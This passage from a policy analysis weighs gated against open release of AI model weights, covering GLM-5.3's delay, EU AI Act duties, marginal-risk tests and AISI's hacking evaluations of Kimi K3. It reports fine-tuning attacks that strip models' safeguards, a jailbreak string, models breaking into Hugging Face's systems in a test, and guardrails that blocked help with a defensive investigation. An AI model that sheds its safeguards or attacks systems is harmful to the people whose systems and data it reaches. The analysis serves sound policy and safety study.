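4. The developer publishes the weights, if the evidence so far supports it.

Until the last step, when the weights are released, the developer can still revoke access. Hosted fine-tuning is a useful compromise because customers can adapt the model to their own data without getting a copy of the weights. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in this approach because it sells such a service, Tinker.

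The company admits it hasn't settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. Until it does, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is waiting for evidence or will publish whenever that suits its business.

Its own model, Inkling, didn't go through these stages. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the full weights were on Hugging Face at launch, while those of the smaller Inkling-Small would follow after testing. Thinking Machines had fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and concluded that they were no more dangerous than existing open models. That may well justify publishing the weights at once, but Inkling's release therefore doesn't test whether staging works.

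### GLM-5.3's two weeks behind a gate

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026 without releasing the weights, is a better test. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it wanted two weeks to test it and strengthen its safeguards. Only selected security partners could use the most sensitive features. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

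The concern had a basis in test results. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for its predecessor and 32.2% for Kimi K3, then the leading open model. The gap between GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 was much smaller on a test of finding flaws, at 84.5% to 80.0%, so the delay mainly withheld the ability to write attacks.

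Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model's weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. By early October, Hugging Face had removed the derivative 何 described, a version for offensive cyber operations. According to Axios, Z.ai had acknowledged in its announcement that it couldn't control how people would modify or use the model once it was published.

It is hard to tell what the two-week delay changed, because the model card lists the hacking scores but no results from the safety testing. If Z.ai used the time to train the model to refuse more requests, it strengthened the safeguard that people can remove most easily. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Z.ai released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while the main model's were still due. How much that undermined the delay depends on how good Flash is at hacking.

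A two-week delay is also short enough that a careless developer might accept it for the publicity. OpenAI and Anthropic go further by requiring organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting flaws. They can enforce that requirement because they don't publish the weights.

### Checks by hosting sites and cloud providers

Tse and colleagues expect that once a model's weights are public, identity checks will move to hosting sites and to companies that run models for others. A hosting site could ask for identification before anyone downloads a frontier model or uploads a derivative of one, which would make its bans on harmful uploaders more effective. However, checks at Hugging Face would do little unless every other major site adopted them, and people could still pass files to each other directly.

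Cloud providers could be a more durable gate because the largest models need a lot of hardware. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and Cornelißen says running it takes at least 217 GB, far more than an ordinary laptop can handle. Many people would have to rent computers from a provider, which can ask who they are and later stop serving them, even though the weights are public.

This gate has weaknesses too. Three high-end chips with 80 GB of memory each would hold a 217 GB model and cost $12 an hour in total, at $4 per chip. That looks like any other small job, and a provider that respects its customers' privacy may not know which model they are running. Compression also makes the gate easier to avoid, since GLM-5.3 would take up about 1,500 GB at two bytes per parameter, about seven times as much as the 217 GB version. Wealthier attackers can buy their own machines, and Tse and colleagues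 think misuse of the largest open models is most likely to come from well-resourced actors.

### Legal duties on people who modify models

Governments can also hold modifiers responsible. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning the organisation that puts it on the EU market under its own name, including by offering it for download. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", they must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The EU presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

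Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the law firm CMS's guide *General-purpose AI models*. As a rule of thumb, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* puts the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. Even above the threshold, the modifier has to document only the changes and the new training data.

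This threshold is far higher than the compute needed to remove a safeguard. If a high-end chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a third of 10^25 operations would take it about 2.3 million hours and cost roughly $9 million. The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the number used in pretraining. An attacker could do about 600 times as much training before reaching a third of the pretraining amount.

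The European Commission set a high threshold so that most people could build on existing models without the burden of being a provider. The threshold is only a rule of thumb, and a regulator might argue that removing safeguards changes a model's systemic risk however little computing it takes. But the Commission says modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Its guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

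Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers with models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. A company has good reason to fear these powers, but an anonymous uploader has no turnover, and the Commission may not know whom to fine.

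### When a penalty changes what a developer releases

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, analyse how developers respond to such rules. Their game has a "generalist", which has built a base model, and a "specialist", which may fine-tune it. Openness runs from 0, meaning no release at all, to 1, meaning that everything is public and free of restrictions. A regulator announces a minimum level of openness and a penalty for falling short of it. The players then move in three steps:

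1. They bargain over how to divide the revenue.
2. The generalist chooses how open to make the model.
3. The specialist decides whether to adopt it and how much to improve it.

Openness makes the specialist's work cheaper, which tends to produce a better final model. But the generalist gives up fees and gets mostly reputation in return.

In one example, the base model is weak, with a performance of 0.1. Without regulation, the generalist keeps it almost entirely closed and each player earns about 0.048. If the regulator demands openness of 0.6 and sets a penalty of 0.05, the generalist complies. The specialist then raises the model's performance to 0.27, and the generalist earns 0.058 and the specialist 0.109. Regulation makes both better off, partly because it also changes the bargain in the generalist's favour.

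With a strong model, however, the generalist can earn a lot without any help. The table uses the same bargain and costs but raises the base model's performance to 1.

| Openness required | Generalist earns by staying closed, before any penalty | Generalist earns by complying | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.74 | More than 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.40 | More than 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | −0.10 | None works |

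If the penalty is too low, the generalist stays closed and pays it as a business expense. If the regulator demands 0.6, the generalist would lose money by complying, so a penalty above 0.92 drives the generalist out of the market.

Qiu and colleagues also derive a general formula for the penalty needed. It assumes that the final model performs equally well whether open or closed, so it can overstate the penalty. For the weak model, the formula gives about 0.2, but the generalist complies at 0.05.

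The regulator in this game wants more openness, and Qiu and colleagues leave out safety risks. A regulator that wants gates would instead penalize publishing, and a developer will publish anyway if publishing is worth more to it than the penalty. Exempting open models from other duties makes publishing more attractive, which is a good reason for the EU to withhold that exemption from models with systemic risk. The game also assumes that the generalist has a partner who bargains over revenue, so it doesn't cover a stranger who downloads the weights without signing anything and makes money from extortion.

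### Excluding models by origin

Buyers can act as gatekeepers for their own organisations. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) covers a 20 November report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. The chairs consider American companies' growing use of Chinese open models a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

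It is easier to check which base model a supplier used than what the supplier intends to do with it. A contract can require the supplier to name the base model, and an ancestry test will catch some false answers. Without such a requirement, a buyer may not know which model they are getting. Composer 2's users didn't know it was built on Kimi, because Cursor didn't mention this at launch.

An origin rule makes some sense if the developer might have hidden a backdoor or might come under pressure from a foreign government, but it is a poor way to judge the people who later modified the model. It would reject a contractor's carefully tested derivative of Qwen and accept a careless derivative of Llama. The rule also does nothing about attackers, because they aren't trying to sell to the government.

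### What gates would keep out

Much of the value of open weights is that people can use them without asking permission. Tse and colleagues mention outside researchers who check developers' claims, hospitals that can't let patient data leave the premises, and communities that adapt models to languages that large companies neglect. Under vetted access, each of them would have to convince a gatekeeper first. A university laboratory could probably do that, but a hobbyist or someone using a pseudonym might not. Still, uploaders with no stated affiliation account for a large share of downloads. Özcan and colleagues accept that strict gatekeeping might eventually leave most of the world without access to the most capable models.

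Restrictions can also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, the guardrails on leading American models prevented those models from helping with the investigation. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. Registration might have solved this problem for a company as prominent as Hugging Face, but a small firm under attack can't wait for approval.

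### How long a gate can hold

A gate provides evidence about the people who have a model only while it is the only way to get the model. Before 28 August, Z.ai had chosen everyone who could use GLM-5.3's most sensitive features. After that date, access to those features was no longer evidence about the user.

Researchers who download a model can leak its weights, either deliberately or by being hacked, whereas partners who use it on the developer's servers never have the weights to leak. A single leak is enough to make the weights public. If each recipient had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them in any month, the chance of a leak would be about 2% in the first month with 20 recipients, and about 91% over a year with 200. A re-upload approved by the developer can have much the same effect, since anyone who downloads a vetted company's public derivative gets most of the original model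 without being vetted.

Supporters of gates reply that the delay itself is useful. Thinking Machines compares staged release to security researchers reporting a flaw privately so the software's maker can fix it before criminals find out. Anthropic followed this approach in April, giving a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could prepare their defences.

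Z.ai's models have found flaws in open-source software. According to eWeek, the company has listed 2,436 of them in 269 projects, and Axios reports that more than 1,000 were critical or high in severity. But attackers can keep using a flaw until somebody fixes it and users install the update.

The value of the delay therefore depends on how quickly defenders work. If half of the remaining vulnerable systems get an update each month, about 70% are still vulnerable after two weeks, but fewer than 2% after six months. Other dangers may take longer to prepare for. Tse and colleagues, for example, suggest that DNA suppliers should screen their orders to guard against biological misuse, and getting all of them to do so would probably take years.

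People also disagree about how urgent the danger is. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with these models, so it has an interest in restricting them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may have been exaggerated, because in July Kimi K3 failed to achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off. That result was reassuring for only a few months, because Kimi K3.1 Pro, which became available to download on 4 November, matched one of Anthropic's strongest models from June in AISI's tests.

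The release of K3.1 Pro also gives a rough limit on how long Z.ai's gate could have helped. GLM-5.3 had scored well below that same Anthropic model on ExploitBench, so K3.1 Pro was probably at least as good as GLM-5.3 at writing attacks. Once K3.1 Pro was out, withholding GLM-5.3 would have achieved very little, so Z.ai could have given defenders at most about 12 weeks from its August announcement. At the rate of updating above, that would have left about 15% of systems vulnerable instead of 70%. A longer delay would have required Moonshot to wait as well.

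## The view that release need not depend on trusting everyone downstream

An access restriction that lasts a few months only postpones the decision to publish weights that some malicious people will download. Supporters of open release accept that such people will get the weights. They argue that the decision should depend on how much more harm those people could do with the model than with the tools they already have, and on how much everyone else would gain.

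Suppose existing tools allow 100 successful attacks of some kind each year, and publishing a model would enable four more. Those four attacks are the marginal risk of the release. Estimating that risk requires some idea of how many downloaders are malicious, but it does not require identifying them. If the model also helped defenders prevent ten attacks, its release would make the public safer even though some downloaders were untrustworthy.

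### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Two months earlier, in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues had called marginal risk the critical question and found little evidence about it. The test has six steps:

1. Specify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
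2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those tools and defences.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that none of the six showed by itself that open models had made society less safe, but they didn't conclude that the six were wrong.

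Kapoor and colleagues then applied the test to two threats and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had free tools for this and defenders could use the same tools. Kapoor and colleagues also knew of no case in which criminals had used an open model to find such flaws. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open image models let someone with no skill make them, sometimes on a phone, and there were already documented victims.

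The result also depends on what one compares the open model with, since a closed model is a less reassuring alternative if people can misuse it too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers compromised the safeguards of OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo through its fine-tuning service, using ten examples and less than $0.20. OpenAI could still respond by closing accounts or changing the service, which a developer can't do for weights it has published.

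Kapoor and colleagues don't offer the test as a complete rule for release. It has no method for weighing benefits against risks, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### What supporters expect from openness

In Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026), more than 200 companies and organisations, including Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, argue for openness. They concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", so they aren't asking anyone to trust the people who modify the models. Their main security argument is that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, and defenders need models of comparable ability to simulate attacks and find weaknesses first. They add that relying on a few closed models creates a few points of failure that outsiders can't examine.

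Customers also gain some independence. A company that sells access to a closed model can raise its price, change its behaviour or retire it. Kapoor and colleagues note that retiring models also prevents researchers from repeating earlier experiments. A hospital with its own copy of the weights doesn't face these problems. This benefit and the main danger both arise because nobody can take back the weights, whether a hospital or an attacker holds them.

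AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) proposes that governments permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if the evidence makes them confident that its risk is unacceptable and that less burdensome measures would not deal with it. Such measures include banks blocking suspicious payments, security companies fixing flaws, and laboratory suppliers controlling what they sell. The article accepts that governments might require independent tests before release and a written justification for the decision.

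The article also stated in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, which is no longer a safe assumption for hacking. A standard of proof also works less well here because a release can't be undone. If confident evidence arrives three months after a release, a government can act on the next model, but the first will already be on thousands of computers.

Gomes makes a different argument, that restricting open models pushes people towards places with less oversight. Only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and 30 of those have the chips AI needs. Elsewhere, people often have to choose between running an open model locally and sending data abroad. Without open models, Gomes expects more unapproved use, more dependence on foreign clouds and more business for providers outside Western regulation.

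The evidence for this is indirect. Smugglers moved at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips in under a year, and 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders in one survey knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. So people evade restrictions, but neither figure measures how many dangerous people a restriction would still stop. Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities.

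Gomes would keep the weights open and put the controls in the chips, which would log large training runs and lose some functions if their owners missed compliance checks. But older chips would remain in use for years, and the log would cover only training runs above a certain size, while removing a model's refusals takes very little computing. Gomes criticizes the EU's threshold for the same reason.

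### Whether openness is a costly signal

Supporters could also argue that publishing weights is itself a costly signal of good faith, because the developer exposes its work to strangers who may look for faults in it and gives up control that it could have sold. By Spence's reasoning, publishing distinguishes a careful developer from a careless one only if the careless one would lose more by doing it.

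The two costs pull in opposite directions. Inspection should hurt a careless developer more, because outsiders will find more wrong with its model. But losing control should hurt a careful developer more, because it minds what people might do with a model it can't recall. Suppose the model is dangerous, and publishing it would bring either developer $7 million in publicity and new business:

| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
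|---|---|---|
| Expected embarrassment from inspection | $1m | $4m |
| Concern about misuse it can't stop | $8m | $1m |
| Total cost | $9m | $5m |
| Publishes for $7m? | No | Yes |

Here, publishing is a sign of carelessness. If the model were harmless, the second cost would disappear, and publishing would cost the careful developer $1 million and the careless one $4 million. Only the careful developer would then publish if doing so were worth $2 million, but both would at $7 million. Openness is therefore better evidence of care when the model is less dangerous, which is also when the public needs that evidence less.

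Commercial benefits can easily outweigh these costs. Among the letter's signatories, NVIDIA and AMD sell chips that open models run on, CoreWeave rents out computers, and Hugging Face hosts the files. A developer can also publish a model that it would lose little by giving away. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI approved the release of gpt-oss partly because the model was behind the frontier, and the company launched the more capable, closed GPT-5 two days later.

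These motives don't make the letter's arguments wrong, and companies that sell access to closed models have an opposing interest. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls Anthropic the most notable company missing from the signatories. OpenAI signed, although its president warned the following month about open models with near-frontier hacking skills.

### What inspection can establish

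Whatever the developer's motives, outsiders can study published weights directly, but they can study a closed model only in the ways the company allows. Kapoor and colleagues caution that publishing weights makes this scrutiny possible but doesn't ensure that anyone does it. Weights also don't show what data the developer used or what people do with the model afterwards.

A flaw found in the original model is better evidence about its derivatives than a good test result is. Suppose testers discover that a model refuses 98% of harmful requests, but that a certain string of characters makes it ignore its instructions. A derivative may well have the same weakness, so its users have good reason to check for it. The refusal rate offers them little reassurance, because whoever modified the model could have reduced it to zero.

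Derivatives also keep the weakness after the developer corrects the original, unless their makers start again from the new version.

### How far open models are behind

The marginal risk of a new open model depends heavily on what attackers can already get. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* both express the gap between open and closed models as the time since closed models reached the same level.

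| Measure | When | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, AISI | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| General ability, Epoch AI | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General ability, Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking, AISI | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The two organisations use different tests, so the last two rows don't show that the gap in hacking has grown. Public tests may also make open models look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for.

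Risk can rise even if the gap between open and closed models stays the same. AISI concluded in December that the gap had broadly held while the hacking ability of openly available models had risen. If closed models become much more dangerous in the spring and open ones follow six months later, the gap is unchanged, but attackers can do much more than before.

### The joint evaluation of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with GLM-5.2, previously the best open model for hacking, and with the leading American models. One test, ExploitBench, consists of 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome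 that runs code from web pages. The other is a simulated company network with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours to break through. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives some of the more exact figures.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws used to run any code the attacker chooses | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
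| Step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 was clearly behind the American models, which supports the view that publishing it would add little to what was technically possible. But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions. K3 attempted the attacks even with its own safeguards on. It was also a real improvement on GLM-5.2, which is the relevant comparison for a criminal whom the closed models would refuse.

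K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models managed it six or seven times out of ten, and all four models that had done it in earlier testing were closed. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and at a 10% success rate, 20 attempts would have an 88% chance of at least one success. At $46 each, AISI's estimate for a similar run with GLM-5.2, those attempts would cost $920.

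This result warrants caution. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network had no defenders, a planted route through it, and no penalty for setting off alarms. At a real company, 19 failed break-ins might well attract attention. UK AISI and CAISI describe the results as preliminary and conclude only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in.

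The Decoder suggests that K3 may have been weaker at hacking than at other work because of its training data. A US government adviser had accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's models, which block advanced hacking requests and so would have supplied few examples. This explanation is a guess, and the weakness didn't last long. Kimi K3.1 Pro, published in November, matched a leading closed model from June.

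### Small risks that add up

Bengio and colleagues object that each release may add an acceptable amount of risk while the total becomes unacceptable. Suppose a rule lets developers publish any model that scores at most ten points above the best open model on a test like ExploitBench. If the best open model scores 24%, five successive releases could raise the top open score to 74%, about the level of the leading American models in July, without breaking the rule.

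Progress has been less gradual in practice. The best open model's score on ExploitBench rose by about eight points with K3 in July and another 22 with GLM-5.3 in August. A developer that compared its model only with the previous best open model would have missed the total gain of about 30 points in roughly two months.

The test as Kapoor and colleagues wrote it avoids part of this problem, because its second and third steps describe a world without open models. Developers tend to use a more convenient comparison, as Thinking Machines did when it judged its Inkling models no more dangerous than existing open models.

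A developer that reasons this way may be right about its own release, because withholding a model protects almost nobody if an equally capable one is already available. But every developer can make the same argument in turn. A fixed limit, such as the red lines in Z.ai's framework, doesn't rise with each release, although it works only if other developers keep to a similar one.

### The head start from closed models

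Supporters can reply that the most dangerous capabilities usually appear first in closed models, which gives defenders a head start, much as a staged release does. AISI likewise treats the delay before open models catch up as time to prepare.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used that time well. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos Preview, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In the previous 14 months it had fixed about 420, or roughly 30 a month.

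But fixing a flaw can also expose it. Firefox's code is public, so an attacker can study a correction before the updated browser reaches users. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such corrections into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A victim would have had to click only once. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious use of open models even to find flaws. Epoch AI's result came from researchers rather than criminals, but it makes the low rating for hacking hard to defend.

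Astral Codex Ten offers a political version of the reply. Governments rarely act before a disaster but react strongly after one, and small AI-assisted attacks should come before very large ones, so there will be time to ban open models if they prove too dangerous. The post acknowledges the argument's main weakness, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that nobody may attempt a small attack before a much larger one becomes possible.

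Defenders have a head start only while open models lag behind closed ones. The AI Frontiers article objects to that lag and calls for openness at the frontier. If developers followed its advice, attackers would get each new capability at the same time as defenders. A supporter of open release therefore can't easily defend it on the ground that closed models come first while also calling for the best models to be open.

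### Whether defences improve faster

The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether defences improve faster than the capabilities that anyone can download. If they do, it matters much less who has the weights. Kapoor and colleagues relied on something like this in 2024. Their low rating for automated flaw-finding assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest enough to use them.

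Some defenders are much faster than others. The table uses AISI's gap of four to seven months to estimate how many vulnerable systems would remain when an open model caught up.

| Share of remaining vulnerable systems fixed each month | Left after 4 months | Left after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% | Almost none |
| 50% | 6% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 66% | 48% |

A browser that updates itself may be close to the first row, and a hospital with old equipment may be close to the last. The same release could therefore be nearly harmless to the browser but dangerous to the hospital. New closed models will also reveal new flaws in the meantime, so slow organisations may never catch up.

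People who follow this closely disagree about whether defenders are likely to win. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, points out that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue and Papadatos could both be right about different targets. Mozilla had an expert team and early access to a closed model, so its success is weak evidence that organisations with neither would succeed.

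A head start helps less against some other harms. No software update stops people from making sexual images of a classmate, and the models that do it are already on their computers. Kapoor and colleagues think it is more feasible to act against the distribution of the images and of models built specifically to make them.

In biology, the defences include screening DNA orders, detecting outbreaks early and stockpiling vaccines. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of how well such measures would work against AI-assisted attacks, and they cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it. These defences protect everyone, including those who didn't pay for them, so companies and governments each have a reason to let others pay.
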